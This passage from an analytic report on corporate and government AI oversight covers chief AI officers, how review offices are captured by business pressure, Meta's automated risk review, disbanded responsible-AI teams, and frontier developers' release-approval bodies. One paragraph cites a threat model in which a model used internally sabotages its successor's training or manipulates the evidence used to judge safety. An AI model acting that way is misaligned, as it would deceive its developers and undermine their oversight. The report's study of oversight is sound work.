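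The survey of security chiefs that Hinton reported supports this caution, since only 22% of those at the largest companies named a chief AI officer or head of AI as the accountable executive. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but many chief AI officers probably leave oversight to somebody else. A company that appoints one may not gain anyone who can test a model or has time to review one.

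### Double roles in US federal agencies

US federal agencies offer better evidence about the post of chief AI officer, because they had to fill it under common rules and many published the results. A 2023 executive order and a March 2024 budget office memorandum required each agency to appoint one within 60 days. The officer had to coordinate the agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks. Agencies could give the title to an existing senior official with significant expertise in AI.

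In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), mostly from Stanford University, checked what agencies had done by 20 October 2024. They searched official websites for the chief AI officers of 266 agencies and looked up each officer's education and career. They also interviewed several officers anonymously, read agencies' budget requests, and scored the plans that agencies had to publish on how they would follow the memorandum. They based their 18 scoring criteria on the budget office's template for these plans, which they reconstructed from phrases that appeared in several agencies' plans.

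Of the 266 agencies reviewed, 80 (30%) had named a chief AI officer. This figure understates compliance, because many of the agencies were parts of larger departments and it was unclear whether each needed its own officer. Among agencies that don't belong to a larger one, 76% had named an officer. All 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a law on financial management, had done so, as had nine of the 11 other large agencies.

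Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) also held another post, most often chief information officer (29%), followed by chief data officer (15%). Only one agency, the Department of Justice, brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs.

The chief AI officers' backgrounds varied widely. Thirty-two had a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 34 had one in another subject, and the researchers couldn't find the degree subject for the other 14. Nineteen had doctorates, including three in computer science. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of these seemed to have worked on AI. Someone without a technical degree can still be a good chief AI officer, and most had useful experience in IT, security or data. But one officer interviewed thought the council where they all meet had too little knowledge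 of AI. Many agencies seem to have settled for experience in IT, although the memorandum called for expertise in AI.

The interviews help explain why. Agencies had little time and often no extra money, and an existing official already knew the agency's systems and people. Some officers said their agencies would resist creating another executive post. Small agencies might not have enough work for a full-time officer. Officers in larger agencies saw more advantages in a dedicated post, because the volume of AI work and the questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press could overwhelm someone who also had another job.

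Most chief AI officers had little funding, whether they were part-time or full-time. About 65% of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer, perhaps enough for one or two employees. That average excludes the Department of Defense, which proposed $435 million for its digital and AI office. The Department of Commerce described AI governance as a "broadly unfunded" requirement. With budgets this small, giving a chief AI officer a few testers might have made more difference than replacing a part-time officer with a full-time one.

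Agencies got much better at publishing AI plans. Only five of 40 agencies had published the plans required by a 2019 executive order. By October 2024, 30 of the 35 major and large agencies had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI. In all, 42 agencies had published plans, and 37 of these plans mentioned an internal body for AI governance, although some of these bodies were older committees given the extra task.

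The plans contained less about how agencies would control AI. Twenty-five of the 42 agencies had written guidance on generative AI or were writing it, but only 14 described safeguards and only nine explained how they would apply them. Thirty-seven agencies planned to train their employees, whereas five planned to set up an AI team and seven to expand one. Wang and colleagues took these figures from published plans, so an agency could have had good safeguards that it didn't describe, or described safeguards that it never used.

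The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a similar improvement. According to Wang and colleagues, the GAO found in 2023 that the government had not completed key requirements of earlier AI laws and orders. It later checked 13 AI management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. These findings help show whether agencies met their deadlines, but hiring people or writing a policy on time doesn't show that anyone reviewed AI systems well.

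Wang and colleagues say that double roles raise doubts about whether these officers can give AI enough attention. Their main results don't compare agencies with and without double-role officers, and none of the company surveys links double roles to worse oversight. Double roles didn't stop the major agencies from publishing plans. All 24 did, and at least 15 of them had officers with double roles, since only nine of the 80 officers had no other post. Nineteen of the 24 met the deadline, including at least ten whose officers had double roles.

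A simple comparison of agencies with and without full-time officers would be misleading. Officers in large agencies saw the most need for a full-time post, and large agencies also tend to have more AI systems and more that can go wrong. If agencies with full-time officers reported more incidents, the reason might be their size, or the officers might be finding problems that a busier official would have missed.

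The budget office replaced the 2024 memorandum in April 2025 but kept the requirement for a chief AI officer and still let agencies give the post to an existing official. Agencies must now publish inventories and waiver reports, which would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could match agencies with a similar number of high-impact uses, then check how many of those uses had a completed impact assessment before going live and how quickly each agency paused the ones that failed.

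Until somebody does this, workload is the best guide. A chief information officer who can spare one day a week for AI will probably manage in an agency with five AI systems, but will have to rely almost entirely on other people's reviews in an agency with 200.

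## Which arrangement withstands pressure from the business

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a system they ought to refuse. Suppose the retailer's head of customer service wants the refund agent live by mid-November and expects it to save $400,000 over the holidays. The reviewer thinks the agent will wrongly refuse refunds to several hundred customers, most of whom will never complain. Each wrong refusal also saves the retailer money, so the harm makes the project look better. The expected savings can be enough to get the agent approved without anyone threatening the reviewer, and if this happens every year, the business has captured the office.

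Researchers have studied how this happens, mostly by interviewing the people it happened to. There is also a public record of how several large technology companies have treated their existing offices and their dedicated AI teams.

### How an office stops refusing

Capture can take years, and there may be no single decision that causes it. At the retailer, it could go like this, whether the reviewers belong to the privacy office or to a new AI office:

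1. The office depends on the business. The chief operating officer sets its budget, decides whether its manager gets promoted, and earns a bonus for cutting costs.
2. Managers judge it on speed. Reviews take 30 days on average, departments complain, and the chief operating officer sets a target of ten.
3. Questions about harm become paperwork. To meet the target, the office stops testing agents on badly written complaints and asks on a form, "Does the system work for all customers?" Every department ticks yes.
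4. The office stops refusing. In the first year it refused eight of 40 projects. In the fourth it refuses none of 120.

The last figure could also mean that departments have learned to submit better projects. The retailer could test this by giving the reviewers a disguised copy of a project they refused in the first year. If they now approve it, their standards have fallen.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Interviewees found product teams friendly on the whole, but ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because product managers controlled the time and the money. One former ethics worker recalled that sometimes no vice president would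 back the team against a launch. Interviewees generally lacked the authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

Academics had repeatedly criticized another large company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because launches already went through reviews and had their own metrics.

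Metrics made persuasion harder. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw such proof. The retailer's reviewer would find this even harder, since wrongly refused refunds show up in the accounts as savings. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

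The classic research on paperwork, by the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman, examines how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination without specifying what employers had to do about it. Personnel managers and consultants devised policies, training and grievance procedures. Judges at first mentioned these measures occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as a defense in some harassment cases. Employers had thus helped define what complying with the law meant. Edelman calls a measure symbolic when it demonstrates attention to the law, whether or not it reduces discrimination.

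Edelman drew on a survey of employers, professional journals, interviews with managers and decades of court decisions. Dobbin, who reviewed her book in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, considers the evidence overwhelming. He adds that symbolic measures do sometimes improve opportunities, but they survive because they work in court. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves the question of when such measures might be effective to future research. That question matters for AI oversight because a form or a committee is symbolic at first and may remain so.

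*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies the theory to privacy offices, using interviews with engineers, privacy staff and software vendors. Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on 125 interviews over four years, according to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship. In Solove's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman describes two companies that had reduced their privacy impact assessments to a small chart on engineers' desks. One told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box.

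Waldman also noticed that privacy staff talked about assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as an investigation or a lawsuit, when the purpose was to find risks to consumers. If a form measures risk to the retailer, the refund agent's mistakes would score close to zero, because a customer who loses a $30 refund is unlikely to sue.

These findings count against the plan to extend DPIAs to AI, but a dedicated AI body can end up relying on the same kind of paperwork. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. They warn that checklists can create an "illusion of completion". They compare this danger to NASA before the Challenger disaster, when engineers and managers followed their risk procedures but gradually came to treat warning signs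 as normal.

Reviewers also have personal reasons to stop objecting. Waldman describes an "access trap", in which privacy staff choose their battles because colleagues may stop inviting them to meetings if they object to everything. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong and saw nothing to protect him. Each choice is reasonable for the person making it, but an office where everyone makes such choices will approve nearly everything.

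The interviews show how capture happens but can't establish how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to recruit 25 participants, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk, or the most frightened may have stayed away. None of the studies counted how many harmful products an office stopped. Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman, thinks many privacy programs are generally good. An earlier study of privacy officers by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also reached more positive conclusions.

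### Meta's privacy review

Meta's privacy review is a demanding test of existing offices because the law protects it unusually well. In 2012, Meta, then called Facebook, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to maintain a reasonable privacy program. According to the FTC (2019), this did not work. Four months after the order became final, the company removed a warning from its main privacy settings page that apps used by a person's friends could obtain that person's data, but it kept sharing the data. The FTC also alleged that Facebook often enforced its rules for app developers according to whether it benefited financially from them, which is close to the standard definition of capture.

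In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, and to accept a much more detailed order for 20 years. The order requires:

- a documented privacy review of every new or modified product before its release;
- an independent privacy committee on the board of directors;
- compliance officers whom only that committee can remove;
- quarterly certificates of compliance, signed separately by Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers, with civil and criminal penalties for false ones;
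- an outside assessor who gathers evidence independently and reports to the board committee.

These rules directly address the first step towards capture, since the chief executive can't dismiss the officers who run the review. They do less about the later steps. The FTC's summary of the order doesn't mention a minimum number of reviewers or a requirement that a person carry out each review. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with this order either.

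In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta expected to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

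Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation. She thought that a company needed more AI to combine speed and quality, but that people had to check it.

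That October, Meta cut staff from its risk organization. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* takes its figure from the New York Times and cites reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing down products. Meta gave a different reason. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so some areas needed fewer people. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that finds its reviewers slow has a good reason to automate their work.

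The size of the cut is hard to interpret. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reports that some of the 100 or more people may have moved to other jobs, and that Meta merged one affected team with the data protection officer's team. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* says the teams seemed to be the ones responsible for complying with the 2019 order, but it doesn't establish the size of Meta's total compliance staff. Losing 100 people would change an office of 300 far more than one of 3,000.

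Radical Compliance also notes that Protti took his product privacy role as part of the 2019 settlement, so the person who announced the cuts was probably one of the people the order was meant to protect from the business. Protti may sincerely believe the automated process is better. Either way, making an officer hard to dismiss doesn't ensure the officer will keep a large staff or insist on human review.

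In March 2026, Meta published its own account of the benefits, Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and its experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI now completes much of this paperwork, checks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and tracks changes in hundreds of data protection laws. It usually does a "first pass", while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new and difficult cases.

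Much of this is plausible. If Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year and each used to need three hours of form-filling, automating the forms would save 90,000 hours, the equivalent of about 50 full-time jobs. Problems are also easier to fix before the code is finished. But Protti gives no error rates, which matter much more at this scale. If AI decides 27,000 of the 30,000 cases and wrongly approves 0.5% of them, 135 harmful projects get through each year. Meta could measure the rate by having experts review a random sample without seeing the AI system's decisions, and publish how often the experts disagreed with the system.

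The privacy group EPIC had criticized the plan six months before Protti's post. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that AI only reproduces patterns and so can't identify new risks. That claim is too strong, because current models can find problems that nobody has described to them. Their argument is more convincing if limited to a system trained on Meta's past decisions, which would learn what Meta used to approve, including its mistakes.

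EPIC's best example also weakens the case for human reviewers. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite a report about an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the document. Employees also said that Zuckerberg had largely ignored objections to letting minors use chatbots designed for romantic role-play. More human review would not have helped if the reviewers shared the company's priorities or its leaders overruled them.

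An AI reviewer has one advantage in resisting pressure, because it has no career to protect and doesn't tire when a product manager keeps arguing. But somebody decides how cautious it should be, and if it makes 90% of the decisions, executives only have to relax its settings once. If 200 people review projects instead, the business has to pressure many of them into giving in, and some will refuse. Meta's board committee or the outside assessor could ask to approve any change that makes the AI reviewer less cautious.

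### What protects a data protection officer

European law protects data protection officers more directly than the FTC's order protects Meta's reviewers. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the company may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The company must also provide the necessary resources, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. If the retailer's chief operating officer cancels the data protection officer's bonus for objecting to the refund agent, the retailer has probably broken the law.

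National law can go further. German law, for example, requires a company to have just cause to remove an officer, even when the reason is unrelated to data protection. The leading case on these rules is *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. FC, X-FAB's data protection officer, also chaired its works council, which represents employees. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer in 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, arguing that the two posts were incompatible. He sued to keep the position.

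The court upheld the principle behind the German rule, but only if the rule doesn't keep someone in the post who lacks the necessary qualifications or independence. It also said that a data protection officer may have other duties, but has a conflict of interest if those duties involve deciding why and how the organization processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts must judge each case on its facts, and Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that FC's two posts were incompatible. The law firm Matheson, in *Two hats, many clashes?*, gives a more common example: a data protection officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

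An officer who also approves AI systems could easily have the same problem. Suppose the retailer also makes its data protection officer head of AI oversight. The officer approves the refund agent on condition that it reads only the last 12 months of orders, keeps its case notes for 60 days and uses customers' past claims to detect fraud. These conditions determine what data the agent uses and for what purpose. When a customer complains that the fraud check was unfair, the officer has to investigate their own decision.

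The answer is less clear if the officer can only block systems that break data protection law. Such a veto resembles the monitoring that the GDPR already requires. But a business whose system is blocked will usually ask what changes would get it approved, and an officer who negotiates those changes is helping to design the system. Approving a tool that uses no personal data, such as the one that writes job advertisements, would not involve deciding how to process anyone's data, but it could still create a conflict if the work left too little time for data protection or put the officer under pressure to please the same managers.

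The protection may also exclude the officer's AI work. Article 38 covers dismissal for performing the officer's tasks, and those tasks concern data protection. An officer who loses a promotion for blocking the advertising tool would find it hard to argue that blocking it was one of those tasks. The law also protects only the officer, not the rest of the privacy office. A company can keep the officer, cut the team from eight people to five, and argue that five are enough.

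The rule on conflicts allows a privacy office to lead AI oversight, because another member of the privacy staff can approve AI systems while the officer only advises. But it bars the officer, who has the strongest legal protection, from approving systems, and leaves that power with someone who usually has no special protection. CMS cites a survey in which 57% of privacy functions had taken on AI governance, so many companies will need to check who advises and who approves.

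### Dedicated teams that companies closed or moved

No law required the companies below to keep these teams. The sizes are approximate and mostly come from press reports.

| Team | Date | Size | Reason the company gave | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | A change to teams that work on specific issues | Mostly to product teams |
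| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022 | Unclear, but all except one lost their jobs | Company-wide losses | Largely ended |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 at its peak, seven at the end | Reorganization, then wider layoffs | Product teams, with policy left to another office |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Unclear | To bring staff closer to product development | Mostly to the generative AI team |
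| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | Unclear | To expand the work | About 90% of staff to Trust and Safety |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Unclear | To integrate the work more closely with other research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Six or seven | Routine reorganization | Other teams |

OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, who led it, left the company.

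Business pressure is clearest at Microsoft. In a 2022 meeting, a recording of which the newsletter Platformer obtained, a vice president told the Ethics and Society team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft moved most of the team to product groups and laid off the remaining members the following March, but kept its larger Office of Responsible AI.

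Twitter is weaker evidence. Elon Musk cut about half of its employees within days of buying the company, so its ethics team might have disappeared even if nobody had objected to its work. In 2021 the team had tested the tool that automatically cropped users' photos and found that it slightly favored white people and women, and Twitter largely stopped using it. Closing the team didn't undo that change, but it left nobody whose main job was to look for other problems.

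A public promise evidently wasn't enough to protect the budget of Superalignment, an OpenAI research team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the following May and wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The team did not approve products, so its closure removed no check on releases.

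Except at Twitter, the companies generally said that the work would continue elsewhere, and there is a case for moving it into product teams. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had their best experiences when they joined a project early, and often met resistance when a team consulted them just before launch. A specialist inside a product team can object in the first weeks of a project, months before a central reviewer might hear of it.

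But moving specialists can also change who controls their careers. If the retailer transfers its AI tester to customer service, the tester will learn about problems with the refund agent much earlier, but will also report to the person who wants the agent live by mid-November. The most important factor is whether specialists keep the power to refuse when they move. Google's move was milder in this respect because most of the reviewers went to one established department, Trust and Safety, which protects Google's services from abuse. At Microsoft, the team scattered across the groups it had advised.

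Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which Krieger had led and which considered the possible downsides of products (Fortune, 2022). Three years later, he criticized Meta's automation plan, describing the kind of self-assessment that remains after a company closes such a team.

### Survival and independence

Existing offices have a better survival record than dedicated AI bodies. Meta offers the closest comparison because both kinds of office answered to the same chief executive. It closed two dedicated teams, Responsible Innovation in 2022 and Responsible AI in 2023, but kept its privacy review. The obvious explanation is that an FTC order requires Meta to have a privacy review until 2039, while nothing required it to keep the other two teams.

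Survival alone doesn't show that an office has withstood pressure, however. By 2025, Meta's review no longer had to approve most updates before they reached users, if the process worked as NPR's documents described. When a company closes a team, the loss is at least obvious. When a privacy office keeps its name and legal duties but leaves 90% of decisions to software and product teams, outsiders may not notice until someone leaks the documents. A company may also close a team because the team was still willing to object, so closure doesn't prove that the business had captured it.

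The divided model has no comparable record. Some of its central teams may have shrunk while existing offices continued their reviews, but no public case clearly shows this. In principle, dividing the work requires the business to win over several offices, but it also lets a manager look for the most accommodating one, especially if nobody has settled which office has the final say.

The published cases are a poor sample of all three arrangements. Journalists write about closures at famous companies, not about a team of six that carries on at an insurer. Nobody has counted the dedicated AI teams, so the seven in the table could be 20% of the total if there are 35, or 1% if there are 700. Press coverage also makes existing offices look more secure than they are, because a privacy team that loses three people rarely makes headlines. Meta's cuts did, partly because of its size and its history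 with the FTC.

Cases where a team stopped a product are even harder to see because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. If one of the closed teams had stopped ten harmful products, the public might know only about its closure. The public record therefore makes dedicated teams look shorter-lived and less useful than they probably are.

### Authority, budget and an outside duty

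These cases fit the view that an office's authority, budget and legal backing matter more than which department it belongs to. The closed teams and Meta's privacy review belonged to different parts of their organizations, but they differed much more in what the law required. Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked in dedicated responsible AI teams, in trust and safety departments and elsewhere, and described similar problems. They wanted mandatory reviews early in a project, money for tests and the authority to require changes. Outside experts without authority seem to fare no better, since the researchers cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

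A duty imposed from outside is the hardest of the three for a company to undo, but Facebook's history shows that having one isn't enough. Facebook was legally required to run a reasonable privacy program from 2012 and, according to the FTC, violated that requirement for years. Edelman's research helps explain why. A word like "reasonable" leaves the company's own staff to decide what the law requires, and they tend to choose what suits the business. The 2019 order is stronger because an outsider can check whether a review took place and who signed the certificate, but it didn't prevent Meta from automating most of the reviews.

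Large penalties give leaders a reason to listen to reviewers. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). That is about an eighth of Meta's revenue last year, and the company says it will appeal. In March, California obtained $50 million and data governance duties from Meta, according to PPC Land. Both cases grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested Facebook data during the 2016 election season, so they are poor evidence of how well the 2019 arrangement works.

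Penalties also arrive slowly. A product manager who ignored a privacy warning in 2015 would have collected ten annual bonuses before the New Mexico judgment. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. If a named executive must sign a certificate every quarter and is personally liable if it is false, the risk falls on someone who can still change the decision.

Waldman doubts that even this would be enough. He sees no way for a program run by a company's own employees to hold it accountable, and would rely on regulators who can see internal documents, monitor companies continuously and impose tough penalties. He may be right about companies whose profits depend on the data they are supposed to protect, but his conclusion doesn't fit every organization. A hospital or a retailer has more to gain from finding out early that a system doesn't work. Regulators also can't review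 tens of thousands of product changes a year at every large company, so people inside the company have to do most of the reviewing.

Where reviewers sit in the organization still has some effect on their independence, because it determines who controls their pay and promotion. A reviewer inside customer service is less independent than one in a privacy office or an AI office that reports to the board. But the choice between a privacy office and an AI office matters less than the protection the board gives it. Most AI reviewers have no legal protection for their independence, so a company that wants an independent office has to provide that protection itself.

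The retailer could copy parts of the FTC's order at little cost. Its board could decide that:

- only the board can dismiss the head of AI oversight or cut the office's budget during the year;
- no agent that pays out money goes live without the office's written approval;
- an executive who overrules the office must sign a statement of the reasons, which goes to the board within a week;
- the board sees the number of refusals and overrides each quarter, along with the results of an outside check on a few approved systems.

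Under these rules, the head of customer service can still get the refund agent launched in November over the reviewer's objection, but an executive has to sign the decision. The board could repeal the rules at its next meeting, but it would have to do so openly, so the reviewer would know they had changed.

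## What frontier AI developers have built

The retailer can keep its refund agent switched off until somebody approves it, but a frontier model can do harm before its developer has a product to approve. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets 2,000 of its engineers use it from April and plans to release it in June. Procurement would have no vendor to question. The privacy office would probably start its review when the product team asks to process customers' data, and by then the model may have been writing the company's own code for two months.

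Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes several risks. A model that employees rely on heavily could sabotage the training of its successor, or manipulate the evidence the company uses to judge whether the successor is safe. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it without safeguards. A model good enough to automate AI research could bring all these dangers sooner. Security offices already work on theft, but no traditional office is responsible for checking whether one model is interfering with the next.

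*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety work has concentrated on a few companies and on the period before release. Training a frontier model costs so much that few organizations can do it, and a company can change a model more easily before release. But the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, expect tests before release to miss more over time. Users can give a model more computing time, connect it to new tools, or combine it with data the developer has never seen. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. A review on release day can therefore come too late for the company's internal use of the model and miss what outsiders build with it afterwards.

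### Who can stop a model

Four large developers have given these decisions to the following bodies and officers:

| Company | Body or officer | Who chooses the members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Decides together with the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees themselves | Must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' behavior |
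| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The company | Gives advice |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit foundation's board | Can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Safety councils | The company | Unclear |
| Meta | Leadership team | The company | Appears to make the decision |

At Anthropic, experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release. The officer also oversees the resources for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, reviews major contracts, and receives reports from employees who think the company has broken its own rules. The policy's approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the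 chief executive. If Anthropic finds that an internal model is much riskier than those it has already analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so employees could be using the model well before outsiders learn of the danger.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be independent of the company's executives and investors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. They have no financial interest in the company and choose new trustees themselves. Their choices include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced, and Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

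The Trust's main power is to elect most of the board, but in practice it may not always hold a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was empty. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing. The board has a new safety and risk committee, and both its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold Trust seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can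 overrule the Trust, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block major decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions would include releasing a dangerous model.

The published policy requires both the Trust and the board to approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. Suppose five companies each want to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each can argue that the other four already create a risk of about 4%, so its own release adds only about one percentage point. If all five accept this argument, the total risk is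 about 5%. Any company with careless competitors can make the same argument, so requiring someone else's approval is sensible. In other cases, the Trust receives the report after the executives have decided, although it can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic doesn't publish how many models the officer or the Trust has delayed, so it is hard to know how either would act under that pressure.

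OpenAI has a more conventional structure. Its Preparedness Framework requires staff to test models for dangerous capabilities, then report the results and the safeguards the model needs. The Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may decide without the group's advice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) nevertheless rate the group the best advisory committee among the 12 companies they studied in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

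When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Because OpenAI made this commitment to public officials, it is harder to withdraw than an internal policy. The following month, Zico Kolter, the computer science professor who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever used this power, because its proceedings are confidential.

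OpenAI's board used an even stronger power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode is weak evidence of how well a committee could judge a model, because the board's complaint was about Altman's candor and not a particular release. But it suggests that a committee that halts an important release needs support from employees and investors, who may lose a great deal of money if the halt lasts.

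It is harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its safety framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as bodies that might review the most dangerous capabilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) Version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function", although the councils may still do the same work.

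Meta's framework mentions a leadership team and commits the company to stop developing a model if its safeguards fail. The commitment applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a terrorist could get the same help from a competitor's model, the commitment would seem not to apply to Meta's. Neither Meta's framework nor Google DeepMind's gives an example of a body stopping a release.

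### Twelve companies' scores

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. For risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median score was 20%. Cohere scored lowest (7%) and Anthropic highest (49%). OpenAI scored 35%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

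No company had a fully established central risk function, an office that coordinates all its AI risk work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 50%, because it has teams with the expertise and authority to intervene. Nine companies scored zero. Eight also scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic had by far the highest score on that measure, at 75%, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them. The officer seems to do both, since the job includes approving models and overseeing compliance with the policy.

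Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the existing independent internal audit that covers the rest of the company. However, the framework doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, which most of the other companies lacked. Two of the committee's four members have AI posts, and the other two are the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The committee is a small version of the divided model at the level where executives decide on releases.

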